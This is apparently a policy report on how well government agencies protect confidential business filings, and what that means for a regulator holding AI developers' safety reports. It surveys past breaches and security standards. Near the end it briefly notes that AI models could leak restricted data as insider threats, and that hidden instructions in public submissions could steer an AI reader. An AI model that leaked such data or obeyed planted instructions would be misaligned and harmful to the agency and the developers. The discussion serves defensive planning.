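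Lack of money is a less convincing explanation at the SEC than at OPM. The SEC was spending over $14 million a year on EDGAR alone, about 6% of its technology budget, according to *Audit of SEC's Progress in Enhancing and Redesigning the EDGAR System* (2017). That money covered running and improving the system as well as securing it, but it was twice what OPM spent on cybersecurity for the whole agency. However, EDGAR was old, and the SEC had been planning to replace it since at least 2008. In 2016 it was still paying a contractor $6.1 million to work out what the new system should do.

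After the disclosure, Clayton hired more security staff and told them to improve the rules for reporting incidents to higher levels of the agency. He had already set up a senior working group on cybersecurity, and the SEC later created a post for a senior adviser on cybersecurity policy. These changes address the delay fairly directly, but the SEC's inspector general concluded that the agency's security program was not "effective" in fiscal 2017, although it had improved since the year before. Sikich's *FY 2024 Independent Evaluation SEC Implementation of the FISMA of 2014* (2024) still recommended better handling of certain incidents.

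The courts recovered little. The table combines three SEC announcements: *Foreign National and American Trader Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020), *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020), and the SEC's notice of the default judgment in July 2021. The entry for Artem Radchenko comes from the criminal case.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
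| Oleksandr Ieremenko | Hacker in Ukraine | Never answered the complaint; $12.4 million penalty by default judgment, July 2021 |
| Andrey Sarafanov | Trader in Russia | Never answered the complaint; $3.3 million penalty by default judgment, July 2021 |
| Sungjin Cho | Trader in Los Angeles | Agreed in November 2020 to pay $175,000 |
| Ivan Olefir and his firm, Capyield Systems | Traders in Ukraine | Agreed in November 2020 to pay $250,000 between them |
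| Igor Sabodakha | Trader in Ukraine | Agreed in April 2020 to pay about $319,000 |
| David Kwon | Trader in Los Angeles | Agreed in April 2020 to pay about $182,000, plus any penalty the court might add |
| Victoria Vorochek | Trader in Ukraine, married to Sabodakha | SEC agreed in April 2020 to drop its charges |
| Artem Radchenko | Recruiter of traders in Ukraine | Criminal charges only |

The settlements come to about $925,000, less than a quarter of the profits. The court fined Sarafanov three times what he had made, but it has no easy way to collect because he is in Russia and ignored the case. Ieremenko and Radchenko also face criminal charges, including wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Both were fugitives when prosecutors announced the charges in January 2019, according to Financial Planning's *SEC sues team of Eastern European hackers over EDGAR breach*.

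The settlements did not test the evidence either. Cho's law firm, Mintz, says it pressed the SEC for months to identify specific evidence, and that the agency then backed off the claims in its complaint and argued more generally that the firm's clients had taken part in a deceptive scheme. That is one side's account. The broad story is still very likely right, since Clayton had acknowledged the intrusion long before anyone was charged, but the link between a particular stolen filing and a particular trade may be weaker than the complaint suggests.

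### What carries over to AI reports?

An AI regulator will probably receive sensitive material that it didn't ask for. A developer might upload a draft to see whether the portal accepts it, or send one to an official and ask whether it is detailed enough. This is quite likely in California, where SB 53 leaves open what the summaries must contain. One person told Financial Advisor that companies used preliminary filings this way, to go back and forth with SEC staff. Telling companies to use dummy data didn't work for the SEC. A regulator could instead give them a program to check a draft's format on their own computers, so the draft doesn't have to leave the company.

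Drafts that do arrive need the same protection as final reports. The SEC's test filings lacked that protection, though the anonymous source in Fortune said they should have had it "in case they do something stupid". A thief may prefer the upload server, a shared mailbox or a backup to the main store of finished reports, which people designing a secure repository naturally think about first.

Deleting old reports would limit the damage from an intrusion like the one at OPM, but it would not have helped here. Deleting every test filing after five minutes would have saved the one from May 19, but ten minutes would have been too late. Few AI reports will lose their value that quickly. Still, a report is usually most valuable on the day it arrives, when it sits on a server that outsiders can reach. The agency should move it somewhere more isolated within minutes, without waiting for an official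 to open it.

The case is less informative about foreign intelligence services. Ieremenko's customers had to trade within hours, and their trades exposed them. An intelligence service that stole the same files to learn about American companies would have left no trace in the stock market, and the SEC might still believe that nobody took anything in 2016. That is probably the most worrying part of the case for anyone planning a repository of AI reports. The SEC discovered the theft because its enforcement division watches for suspicious trades, and an AI regulator would have no similar way to learn that Beijing had read its files. But a service that wants AI secrets has many other ways to get them, and this case can't show whether it would target the regulator.

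In the past few weeks, the precedent has become more relevant to criminals who want to trade on stolen information. Anthropic filed for a share offering on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, *Anthropic files S-1 with the SEC for proposed initial public offering*). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 and opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The previous record holder, SpaceX, which also develops AI, had listed only in June. OpenAI may follow, since Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, described it and Anthropic as in something of a race to go public.

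Some AI reports would be easier to trade on than earnings reports. If a listed developer reports a serious incident to New York's new office on a Tuesday and the newspapers learn of it on Friday, a thief who reads the report on Tuesday evening has more than two days to bet against the shares. The trader on May 19 had about 20 minutes. Shares in a company as large as Anthropic probably also trade in such volume that a bet of a few million dollars would not stand out.

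But most AI reports are not meant for publication. Someone who steals an earnings report knows that investors will soon see the same figures, and usually on what day. If a thief learns instead that AI agents now use a fifth of a developer's computing power, he can't tell when or whether investors will find out, and the price may not move until they do. Incident reports and launch dates are therefore the main risk, because that news tends to come out. Thieves would also have far fewer chances to trade. At the EDGAR group's average of $26,000 per release, 40 regular filings a year would bring in about $1 million, even if every developer were publicly traded and every filing moved the price. That is enough to interest a criminal, though a single well-timed incident report about a company of Anthropic's size could be worth more than all the others combined.

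## How have other government stores of confidential business data fared?

Whether the OPM and EDGAR breaches were typical depends on how other agencies have fared, especially those holding information that companies had to submit. Suspected state hackers have stolen data from several of them, and insiders have stolen data from others. At least two intruders got in but apparently took nothing, and a few stores have long and fairly good security records.

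### Break-ins through a supplier's product

The closest match to a repository of AI risk reports was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which CISA ran for a program to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Companies that held more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical had to report what they had and how they stored it. If the program covered their plant, they also had to assess its vulnerabilities and submit a security plan. Anyone who stole these files would have had a description of each plant's weak points, written by the people who knew them best.

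An intruder reached this system on January 23, 2024. CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter that the intruder had planted a webshell, a small program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti device that gave staff remote access, and had used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on January 26 and took the system offline. It found no sign that anyone had got past the device or copied any data.

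CISA had encrypted all the files and kept the keys where the intruder's access did not extend. Unlike X2 at OPM, this intruder had no account that was allowed to read the files, which is when encryption helps most.

CISA found no evidence of theft but could not be certain there was none, and it warned everyone whose information the intruder might have seen. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people. The notification letter is dated June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. It covered submissions from June 2007 to July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority lapse. CISA was therefore still holding 16 years of information about plants it no longer had the power to regulate.

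Cybersecurity Dive linked the intrusion to Ivanti flaws that many attackers were exploiting at the time. CISA tells other federal agencies to fix flaws like these. NIST had published two such Ivanti flaws on January 12, eleven days before the intrusion, according to an FBI affidavit released by the Department of Justice (2025).

The affidavit mainly concerns a break-in at the Treasury Department later that year. Hackers stole a key from BeyondTrust, which supplied the department with software for remote technical support, and used it to get into employees' computers. The FBI says the activity lasted from about September 2 to December 6, 2024, when BeyondTrust changed the key. BeyondTrust told the department two days later.

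Bleiberg and Tarabay (2025), citing an internal account of the incident, reported in *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* that the hackers reached more than 400 Treasury computers and over 3,000 unclassified files. The hackers focused on documents and worked outside office hours to avoid notice. They did not get into the department's email or classified systems.

Some of the material concerned investigations by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can block foreign investments on national security grounds. Companies give it confidential details of their owners, technology and customers, and the law requires them to file for some deals. Three US officials told CNN that the hackers had breached the committee's office (Lyngaas, *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*).

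This is probably the best evidence that a foreign state will target a regulator that holds business secrets. But China may have been more interested in how the committee judges Chinese investments than in the companies' own information, and nobody has published how much company information was in the files. An AI regulator would have both kinds of material. A foreign government could learn from the examiners' notes what Washington knows about a developer and what action it is considering.

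The US government blames the attack on Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai. The Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) describes him as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The FBI connected payments for some of the servers used in the attack to an account in Yin's name. Chinese officials called the accusation groundless, and the affidavit only had to show probable cause, but the payments make this attribution firmer than most.

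The FBI describes Yin as a professional who hacks for profit. An associate, Zhou Shuai, sold stolen data to Chinese buyers, including a company whose main customers were the Ministry of State Security and the police ministry. A hacker who knows a willing buyer could steal and sell a developer's reports without knowing anything about AI. The affidavit also ties servers that Yin rented to attacks on Ivanti devices in December 2023 and January 2024, but nobody has publicly identified him or anyone else as the intruder at CISA.

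Attackers can also target a supplier directly. In October 2026 an attack on BAE Systems disrupted the system it runs to send bankruptcy notices for every federal bankruptcy court, according to U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026). Court officials declared an emergency so that judges could extend deadlines. *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion* (Greig, 2026) reports BAE's own assurance, about two weeks after the attack, that nobody had extracted any data. An outage at an AI filing portal would affect far fewer people, but a developer with 24 hours to report an imminent danger would need another secure way to report it.

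### Email and sealed court files

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 1,010 banks and branches of foreign banks. The banks alone hold $16.7 trillion, about two-thirds of all US bank assets, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). OCC examiners can demand almost any information from a bank, and much of what they learn would be valuable to a trader or a hacker.

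Intruders read email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, for about 20 months. They had access to more than 150,000 messages from June 2023 onward, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors (Claims Journal, 2025). A draft letter to Congress put the number of affected regulators at 103, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident*. The intruders used a service account, which normally belongs to software rather than a person, that had administrator privileges over the email system.

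A Microsoft security team, not the OCC, noticed odd activity on the account in February 2025 and traced it to a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. The OCC confirmed the intrusion and shut the account the next day.

The OCC (2025) acknowledged in April that the stolen emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* adds that they also covered banks' cybersecurity assessments and operational vulnerabilities. The intruders didn't need to breach BankNet, the OCC's dedicated platform for receiving information from banks, because examiners had emailed one another so much sensitive material. An AI regulator with an excellent portal could lose developers' reports in the same way,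 for example if one examiner emails a summary to another.

The first public notice made the breach sound much less serious than it was. On February 26 the OCC (2025) reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. Several banks reportedly didn't learn how serious it was until the press covered it in April. JPMorgan Chase and BNY Mellon then reportedly stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically.

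A breach can therefore reduce a regulator's access to information, even when it is legally entitled to that information. AI developers would find it hard to refuse a mandated report outright, but in California they could respond to a breach by making their quarterly summaries very short.

The OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed the attack on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal findings. The agency has since tightened its Microsoft 365 settings and added alerts for changes to them. When the OCC notified Congress, the government had not publicly said who carried out the attack.

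Companies in federal lawsuits often have to hand over trade secrets, which the judge may then seal. The courts' filing system also contains sealed records from criminal and espionage cases. Hackers had access to protected records in this system for several years, according to Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025). They used stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server, and searched specifically for sealed documents. Two people familiar with the matter said investigators had found evidence that a Russian state-sponsored group was involved.

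The hackers reportedly targeted cases about spying, fraud, money laundering and foreign agents. Nothing public suggests they wanted companies' trade secrets, although they could have used the same access to look for them.

The courts also had plenty of warning. Hackers had breached the same system in 2020, and the later attack targeted similar weaknesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025). *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* (Leiserson, 2025) leaves open whether these were separate incidents or one long series. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (2025) called the attacks sophisticated and persistent, but the courts began introducing multi-factor login for the system only in May 2025.

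More than 20 courts have since barred electronic viewing of sealed documents, even those filed electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). Some also required paper copies. This must be a nuisance for a busy court, but it would be manageable for a regulator with 40 regular filings a year. The courts are also speeding up work on a new system. It could cost $800 million, and they are raising fees for online records to help pay for it, as Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades* reports.

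### Insiders

Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), used his access to take Donald Trump's tax returns and gave them to *The New York Times*. In 2020 he took the records of thousands of the richest Americans and gave them to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to five years in prison in January 2024.

The IRS later counted more than 400,000 taxpayers affected by Littlejohn's theft, and nearly nine in ten of them were businesses, although people usually describe it as a theft of rich individuals' tax data. Littlejohn worded his database searches broadly so that they wouldn't look like searches for particular people. He then uploaded the records to a private website to get around the controls on large downloads. ProPublica began publishing stories based on them in June 2021, most of a year after he took them.

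Encryption and two-factor login do not stop someone like Littlejohn. A background check might not have helped either, since his motive was political and nobody abroad was paying him. He wanted the data published, and its publication also revealed the theft.

Another insider, Cheng Yi Liang, was a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who used the agency's internal tracking system to see which drugs it was about to approve or reject. Over nearly five years he traded on this information through other people's accounts and made, or avoided losing, more than $3.7 million. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2012. His scheme was much like the EDGAR group's later one, except that his involved no hacking.

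### Do any stores have a clean record?

Apart from the Liang case, drug regulators have a mixed record of protecting confidential data. In October 2013 an intruder got into an online system that the FDA used for submissions and obtained details of about 14,000 user accounts. There is no public evidence that the intruder took the companies' drug files.

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack, and BioNTech said the intruders had accessed documents from its application for the Covid-19 vaccine it had developed with Pfizer. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* later reported that Russian spies had got in through a weakness in the agency's two-step login, and that Chinese hackers had targeted the agency earlier that year. Neither Russia nor China has accepted responsibility.

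Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021. The agency said that some had been altered before they were posted, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Unlike tampering inside a repository, a doctored leak can do harm even if the developer still has the original. If a thief published a real incident report with one invented paragraph, the developer could disprove it only by releasing the genuine text, which it would want to keep secret.

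The US Census Bureau has a better record. It requires businesses to answer detailed questions about their sales and costs, and no major theft of those answers is publicly known. On January 11, 2020, attackers broke into its remote-access servers through a flaw that was already public and installed a backdoor. The bureau's firewalls stopped the backdoor from contacting the attackers, according to a later report by the Commerce Department's inspector general. But the bureau did not notice the attack until January 28, so its firewalls protected it more than its monitoring did.

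The most encouraging example may be nuclear safeguards information, which describes how power plants defend themselves against attack. It is unclassified, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules bar it from any computer network that unauthorized people can use. No major theft of this material from the commission is publicly known, although Nextgov reported in 2014 that hackers had broken into the commission's ordinary computers three times in about three years, twice from abroad. If these accounts are complete, keeping the sensitive files off everyday systems protected them.

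### How the break-ins compare

In this table, time to detection runs from the first known access until somebody noticed.

| Store | Type of data | Route of entry | Time to detection | Known loss | Who is blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, chemical plants | Vulnerability assessments, security plans | Flaw in remote-access device | 3 days | None found | Nobody named |
| OCC | Bank supervision emails | Service account with administrator privileges | About 20 months | Access to over 150,000 emails | Nobody named in April 2025 |
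| Treasury, including CFIUS | Foreign-investment investigations and other unclassified files | Key stolen from a supplier | About 3 months | Access to over 3,000 files | Chinese state-linked hacker |
| Federal courts | Sealed filings | Stolen credentials, outdated server | Unclear; access lasted years | Sealed documents | Russian state hackers, according to unnamed sources |
| Bankruptcy notices | Notices to parties in bankruptcy cases | Attack on the contractor that runs the system | Unclear | None, according to the contractor | Nobody named |
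| European Medicines Agency | Vaccine application | Weakness in two-step login, according to *de Volkskrant* | Unclear | Documents, some later published | Russian spies, according to *de Volkskrant* |
| IRS | Tax records | Contractor with legitimate access | Most of a year | Records of over 400,000 taxpayers | Charles Littlejohn, convicted |
| FDA | Coming drug approvals | Employee with legitimate access | Nearly 5 years | Advance knowledge of decisions | Cheng Yi Liang, convicted |
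| Census Bureau | Survey systems | Flaw in remote-access servers | 17 days | None known | Nobody named |

The intruder apparently took nothing in the two cases with the shortest detection times. Speed may have helped CISA, but 17 days would have been enough time to copy the Census Bureau's files if the attackers had been able to reach them. Both agencies had a second barrier beyond the initial point of entry.

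Outsiders alerted the OCC and the Treasury to their breaches, and an outsider also alerted OPM to its first intruder. A small regulator that moved its reports off commercial email and cloud services would be harder to break into, but it would lose monitoring by companies like Microsoft, which can see unusual activity across thousands of customers, and would have to arrange for someone else to monitor its systems.

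None of the intruders is known to have broken any encryption. Most got in with working passwords or keys, or through known flaws. States may still have better methods, since they would use them only where simpler ones failed, and thefts by such methods are the least likely to appear in any table.

### How likely is an agency to lose such data?

Anyone who tries to turn these cases into a yearly breach rate runs into two biases that pull in opposite directions.

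Thefts by states often stay secret because a spy, unlike the EDGAR traders, can use what he steals without exposing himself. The OCC's intruders might still be reading its email if Microsoft had not noticed them, and governments sometimes do not disclose the thefts they find. The count of known breaches is therefore too low. The detection times in the table are probably too short, because they exclude intrusions that are still undetected.

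Newspapers report data breaches, but not the years when nothing is stolen from, for example, the Census Bureau's business surveys. A search for cases therefore finds mostly breaches, which may give the impression that nearly every agency loses its files. Hundreds of government offices in the US and Europe receive confidential data from companies, and most of them have never appeared in such a search.

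Six agencies or court systems are known or reported to have had confidential business files or sealed records stolen between 2016 and 2025: the SEC (counting EDGAR), the IRS, the European Medicines Agency, the federal courts, the OCC and the Treasury. As a rough estimate, if 30 stores were comparable, that is six thefts in 300 store-years, or 2% a year. If 300 were comparable, the rate is 0.2%. If only a quarter of thefts become public, the true rates would be 8% and 0.8%. The plausible range is therefore 0.2% to 8% a year, leaving aside disagreements about which stores to count.

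Clean records don't narrow this range much. A store with a 5% yearly chance of a theft would still go 30 years without one about 21% of the time. If half of all thefts went undetected, it would appear clean about 47% of the time. The record on nuclear safeguards information is good news, but it is compatible with a risk that most AI developers would find alarming.

An average across all government stores would also be the wrong figure for AI reports. Foreign intelligence services choose targets for their value, and confidential business data ranges from surveys of shoe factories to CFIUS files. The courts, the Treasury and the OCC all hold material that a rival state would badly want, and intruders got into all three. In the fall of 2024, hackers were reading files at the Treasury and email at the OCC, a Treasury bureau, while the courts were hiring a security firm to deal with their breach.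 If AI reports are as interesting to spies as these files, a figure toward the upper end of the range seems more realistic than one near the bottom, though it may be too pessimistic if the reports contain as little of interest as California's rules allow.

The evidence is better on how breaches happen than on how often. Attackers got into these agencies by several routes, so a regulator that closed only one of them would still be exposed. Intruders who get in don't always take data. Attackers breached CISA and the Census Bureau but seem to have left without their files. Two cases are too few to estimate how much a second barrier to theft reduces the risk, and both depend on the agencies' own investigations having missed nothing.

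Federal agencies must tell Congress about major security incidents, as the OCC did in April 2025. An analyst with access to those notices could count the known thefts properly, but better numbers would also require a list of all comparable stores, including those that had no incidents, and nobody seems to keep one.

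## How strong would an agency's security have to be?

A receiving agency has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out and estimate how much effort they would make. It can't base its security on an average breach rate, because the thieves who matter most pick their targets. RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies can protect model weights, created a scale of attackers for decisions like this, with five steps called operational capacities (OCs). The last column below is a judgment about AI filings and is not part of the scale.

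| Capacity | Largest operation it covers | Typical attackers | Who might want the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | Hardly anyone, except by accident |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | A criminal who finds the portal while looking for weak government servers |
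| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Traders' hackers, like the EDGAR group; a rival company's spies; an official with debts |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year, $10 million, plus the help of a state | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Any state that wants its developers to catch up |
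| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | A state that ranks these filings among its most important targets |

The main threat is probably OC4. The most capable states can run more than 100 of these $10 million operations every year. Anthropic alone spent about a thousand times that amount on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A government that wants to catch up in AI could easily justify spending $10 million to steal the confidential figures of every leading American developer.

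An OC5 operation would more likely target the developers themselves, because their model weights are worth far more than their filings. But an intelligence service that has spent years finding a secret way into a common email product can use it against an agency as well with little extra effort. An agency can't rule out such an attack, though it would be unwise to base its whole security budget on one.

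### What each level of protection adds

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each kind of attacker with an insight security level (ISL), a list of measures that should usually stop it. ISL1 is meant to stop OC1, ISL2 to stop OC2, and so on. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and those the 2024 study recommends for model weights at the same level.

ISL1 and ISL2 consist of ordinary good practice. Staff log in with more than a password, and the organization encrypts its disks and runs intrusion-detection software on important computers. At ISL2 it also trains staff in security, closes the accounts of people who leave, disposes of old hardware safely, and shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Most of these measures are cheap and hardly slow anyone down.

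At ISL3, staff begin to notice the restrictions. The organization classifies documents by sensitivity, and its file system enforces the labels. It divides the network into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. It bans personal devices and USB sticks. It runs an insider-threat program that includes screening of new employees, spot checks, and software that flags unusual behavior by people with legitimate access. Sensitive subjects go into named compartments, each with its own list of authorized readers.

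A workplace at ISL4 resembles an intelligence agency more than an ordinary office. Sensitive work takes place on networks with no outside connection, in rooms that block radio signals and muffle sound. It takes two people to open the most sensitive files. Staff have to report certain personal relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. ISL5 adds physically isolated facilities, a ban on remote work, government clearances or equivalent vetting, and possibly living quarters on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

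A regulator could reach ISL4 with less disruption to its work than a developer could. A developer's methods are spread across code, laptops, chat messages and engineers' heads, because its engineers need them every day. A regulator receives a few dozen finished documents a year, for about a dozen readers, and could keep them all in one room. Confining a developer's methods to one room would stop most of its research.

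ISL5 would suit a regulator badly because, if each developer's filings formed a separate top compartment, no official could compare two developers' filings, which is a large part of the reason for collecting them. A sensible target might be ISL3 for figures that are already mostly public, and ISL4 for unfixed weaknesses and anything that reveals a method.

### How much weight can the levels bear?

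The levels rest on expert judgment. In May 2025 RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten through worksheets, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attackers could use each route of attack and how well defenses would counter it. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' and adjusted levels that were too weak or too strict.

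Their catalog lists 44 routes of attack. Of these, 38 come from the 2024 study, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. The other six, such as drawing an employee out in conversation, matter more for stealing ideas than for stealing large files. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A shielded room does little good if an agency leaves those routes open.

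Nobody has tested the levels by having real attackers of each capacity target organizations at the matching level. The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about the expensive measures at higher levels. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that it was worth the cost. Only one of the 20 experts had expertise in AI research. RAND wrote the levels for developers. It doesn't rank the measures within a level or present the levels as a standard that an auditor could enforce. A regulator can still use them as a checklist, but meeting ISL4 doesn't guarantee that a state's attack will fail.

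### The standards agencies already work under

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) already requires each US agency to protect its information from unauthorized access, use and disclosure, as USAID OIG's *FISMA* explains. Each agency's inspector general assesses its security program every year.

Under FISMA an agency rates each of its systems low, moderate or high, based on how much harm would follow if someone stole the information, altered it or made it unavailable. The agency judges the harm in each of these three cases as limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic, and the worst of the three sets the rating. The rating determines which controls the agency must start from in SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. A high rating brings more controls and stricter versions of them.

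This procedure could easily underrate a store of AI filings. The rating is based on how much harm a theft would do and doesn't account for who would attempt one. The federal standard also defines harm as harm to individuals or to the agency's own operations and assets, and does not mention the companies whose secrets the agency holds. An official could follow the procedure faithfully and still rate files "moderate" when an OC4 attacker wants them.

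Agencies can correct for this by designating a system a high-value asset. White House guidance allows the designation for information of high value to the government or its adversaries, and these filings fit that description well. One sentence in a reporting law could require both the designation and a high rating.

SP 800-171 is a shorter list of requirements for outside contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law or policy requires the government to protect. SP 800-172 adds stricter measures for CUI that skilled, persistent attackers are likely to target. Contractors have to follow these documents only if their contracts require it. The auditors in the FRONTIER Act would work for the developers, not the government, so the rules for licensing them would have to impose the same duties.

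An agency that stores filings in a commercial cloud must normally use a service approved through FedRAMP, a federal program that has traditionally sorted services by the same three ratings. Classified information goes on separate networks, under separate rules that require cleared staff and approved rooms.

RAND doesn't match its security levels to these standards, so the matches in the table are rough judgments based on the kinds of measures each level and standard includes.

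| RAND level | Nearest US government standard | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | SP 800-53 at low | Private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | SP 800-53 at moderate; SP 800-171; a cloud service approved at moderate | Limits on using sensitive methods to train AI |
| ISL3 | SP 800-53 at high; SP 800-172; a cloud service approved at high | Codeworded compartments for particular subjects |
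| ISL4 | Networks and rooms for classified information | A ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside servers |
| ISL5 | The most tightly restricted top-secret programs | Separate suppliers for each compartment |

If the match is about right, an agency could follow every rule for a moderate system and still be two levels below what it would need against an OC4 attacker.

FISMA doesn't bind state agencies, but California uses many of the same documents. According to Cal OES's *Summary of Progress on the Cal-Secure Multi-Year Horizon Roadmap* (2025), state auditors check agencies' policies against the state's own manuals, using a framework based on SP 800-53. The California Military Department also tests agencies' defenses, partly by trying to break in. State law requires one of these two reviews every two years.

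The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so a 2023 regulation on cybersecurity in EU institutions covers it. Each institution must assess its risks, adopt a cybersecurity plan and report significant incidents to CERT-EU, the institutions' computer emergency team. The regulation lists the subjects the plan must address but lets each institution choose measures that fit its risks. The Commission has separate rules for classified information.

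### One filing, from upload to briefing

Suppose the invented developer whose filter against hacking requests fails in long conversations uploads its quarterly filing on a Monday. In a careless office there could be 13 copies by Friday:

- one on the portal, one in the archive and one in the archive's backup
- three on analysts' laptops
- three in the email system: the sender's, the recipient's and the backup
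- one in the logs of an AI tool
- one on a contractor's computer
- two on paper, for the minister and an aide

The upload portal has to be reachable from the internet, so a remote attacker will probably try it first, through a software flaw or a stolen login. Strong login checks and quick software fixes stop many such attempts. A better design would encrypt the filing on the developer's computer so that only a machine in the agency's reading room could decrypt it. An intruder who got into the portal would then be unable to read the filing. CISA protected its chemical-plant files in a similar way.

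**Storage.** The archive doesn't need an internet connection, so the more likely thief is someone who already has access to it. That could be a department's system administrator, an employee of the cloud company, or an intruder using either one's account. The agency can let administrators maintain the machines without letting them read the files, and grant extra rights only for the hours when they need them. The backup needs the same protection, since RAND's catalog of attack routes includes less secure copies of sensitive data.

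Attackers can also get in through software that the whole department shares, as the SolarWinds hack showed. The archive should run as few programs as possible, and technicians should check updates before installing them. Checking delays security fixes, but an archive with no outside connection can usually wait a few days for them, unlike the portal, which is exposed and needs them at once.

An analyst's everyday computer is a weak point because it also handles email and opens websites. The agency could let people read filings only on machines that have no email, web access or USB ports, and log every file that anyone opens. At a tax agency, an insider's searches can go unnoticed among millions of others, but this agency would have so few readers and filings that a supervisor could review the whole log every week and ask why someone opened a file unrelated to their work.

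Software can stop an analyst from attaching a labeled document to an email, but it may miss two sentences that the analyst retypes from memory. Analysts will use ordinary email, as the OCC's examiners did, unless they have a convenient way to discuss filings inside the isolated system.

A contract engineer hired by the agency to check the developer's compute figures can read them in the same room, on the same machines, and take nothing away. This arrangement costs less than also securing the contractor's office, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers impose it on their own auditors.

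**AI tools.** An analyst with five long filings to compare will want an AI model to help. If the analyst pastes them into a commercial chatbot, the text goes to the servers of an AI company, which may compete directly with the developer that wrote it. An internal tool carries a different risk, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI systems with broad access can show restricted information to employees who aren't authorized to see it.

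*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat AI models as potential insider threats, because models have authorized access and can leak information deliberately or by mistake. Many existing insider-threat rules apply only to "a person" and may not cover AI models. The evidence for deliberate leaks comes mostly from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behavior, so accidental leaks seem the more immediate risk for a regulator. The paper recommends testing models in the setting where they will work and monitoring them continuously.

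An agency could still allow AI in the reading room. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and the agents that staff create on it may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. A regulator could run a model on its isolated machines, give it only the files its user may read, and delete the conversation afterwards. It should also keep the model away from public submissions. California's portal accepts reports from private citizens, and a report could contain hidden instructions meant to steer an AI that reads it.

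**The briefing.** Ministers and their US equivalents are obvious targets for spies, and the hackers who breached the US Treasury reportedly got into Secretary Janet Yellen's computer. But the minister needs to know only that a safeguard is failing, that the developer expects to repair it in six weeks, and whether the government should act sooner, so the briefing paper can leave out how to get past the filter. Officials can hand over one printed page in a room without phones and collect it when the meeting ends. A spy who photographed the page would learn that a flaw exists but would still have to find it.

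No control can stop the minister from mentioning the flaw at dinner, and careless conversation was one of the main worries of RAND's experts.

In the careful office, the portal deletes its copy of the filing after passing it on. That leaves the archive, its encrypted backup, and a page that would be of little use to a thief.

### Do agencies meet their own standards?

The Department of Commerce, which would house the FRONTIER Act's new office, scored below the level a security program normally needs to count as effective. That level is 4 on the 1-to-5 scale used by both its inspector general and OPM's. In fiscal 2024, the department scored 2 for identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks and responding to them, and 3 for recovering from them, according to Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025). None of these scores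 had improved from the year before. Data from the department's security monitoring was missing or wrong, and the office of its chief information officer had a 35% staff shortage.

In its March 2026 *Semiannual Report to Congress*, Commerce OIG still did not consider the program effective overall. Commerce OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department’s Enterprise Cybersecurity* found that even NIST, the part of Commerce that writes the government's security standards, did not consistently control and thoroughly test changes to the department's monitoring system.

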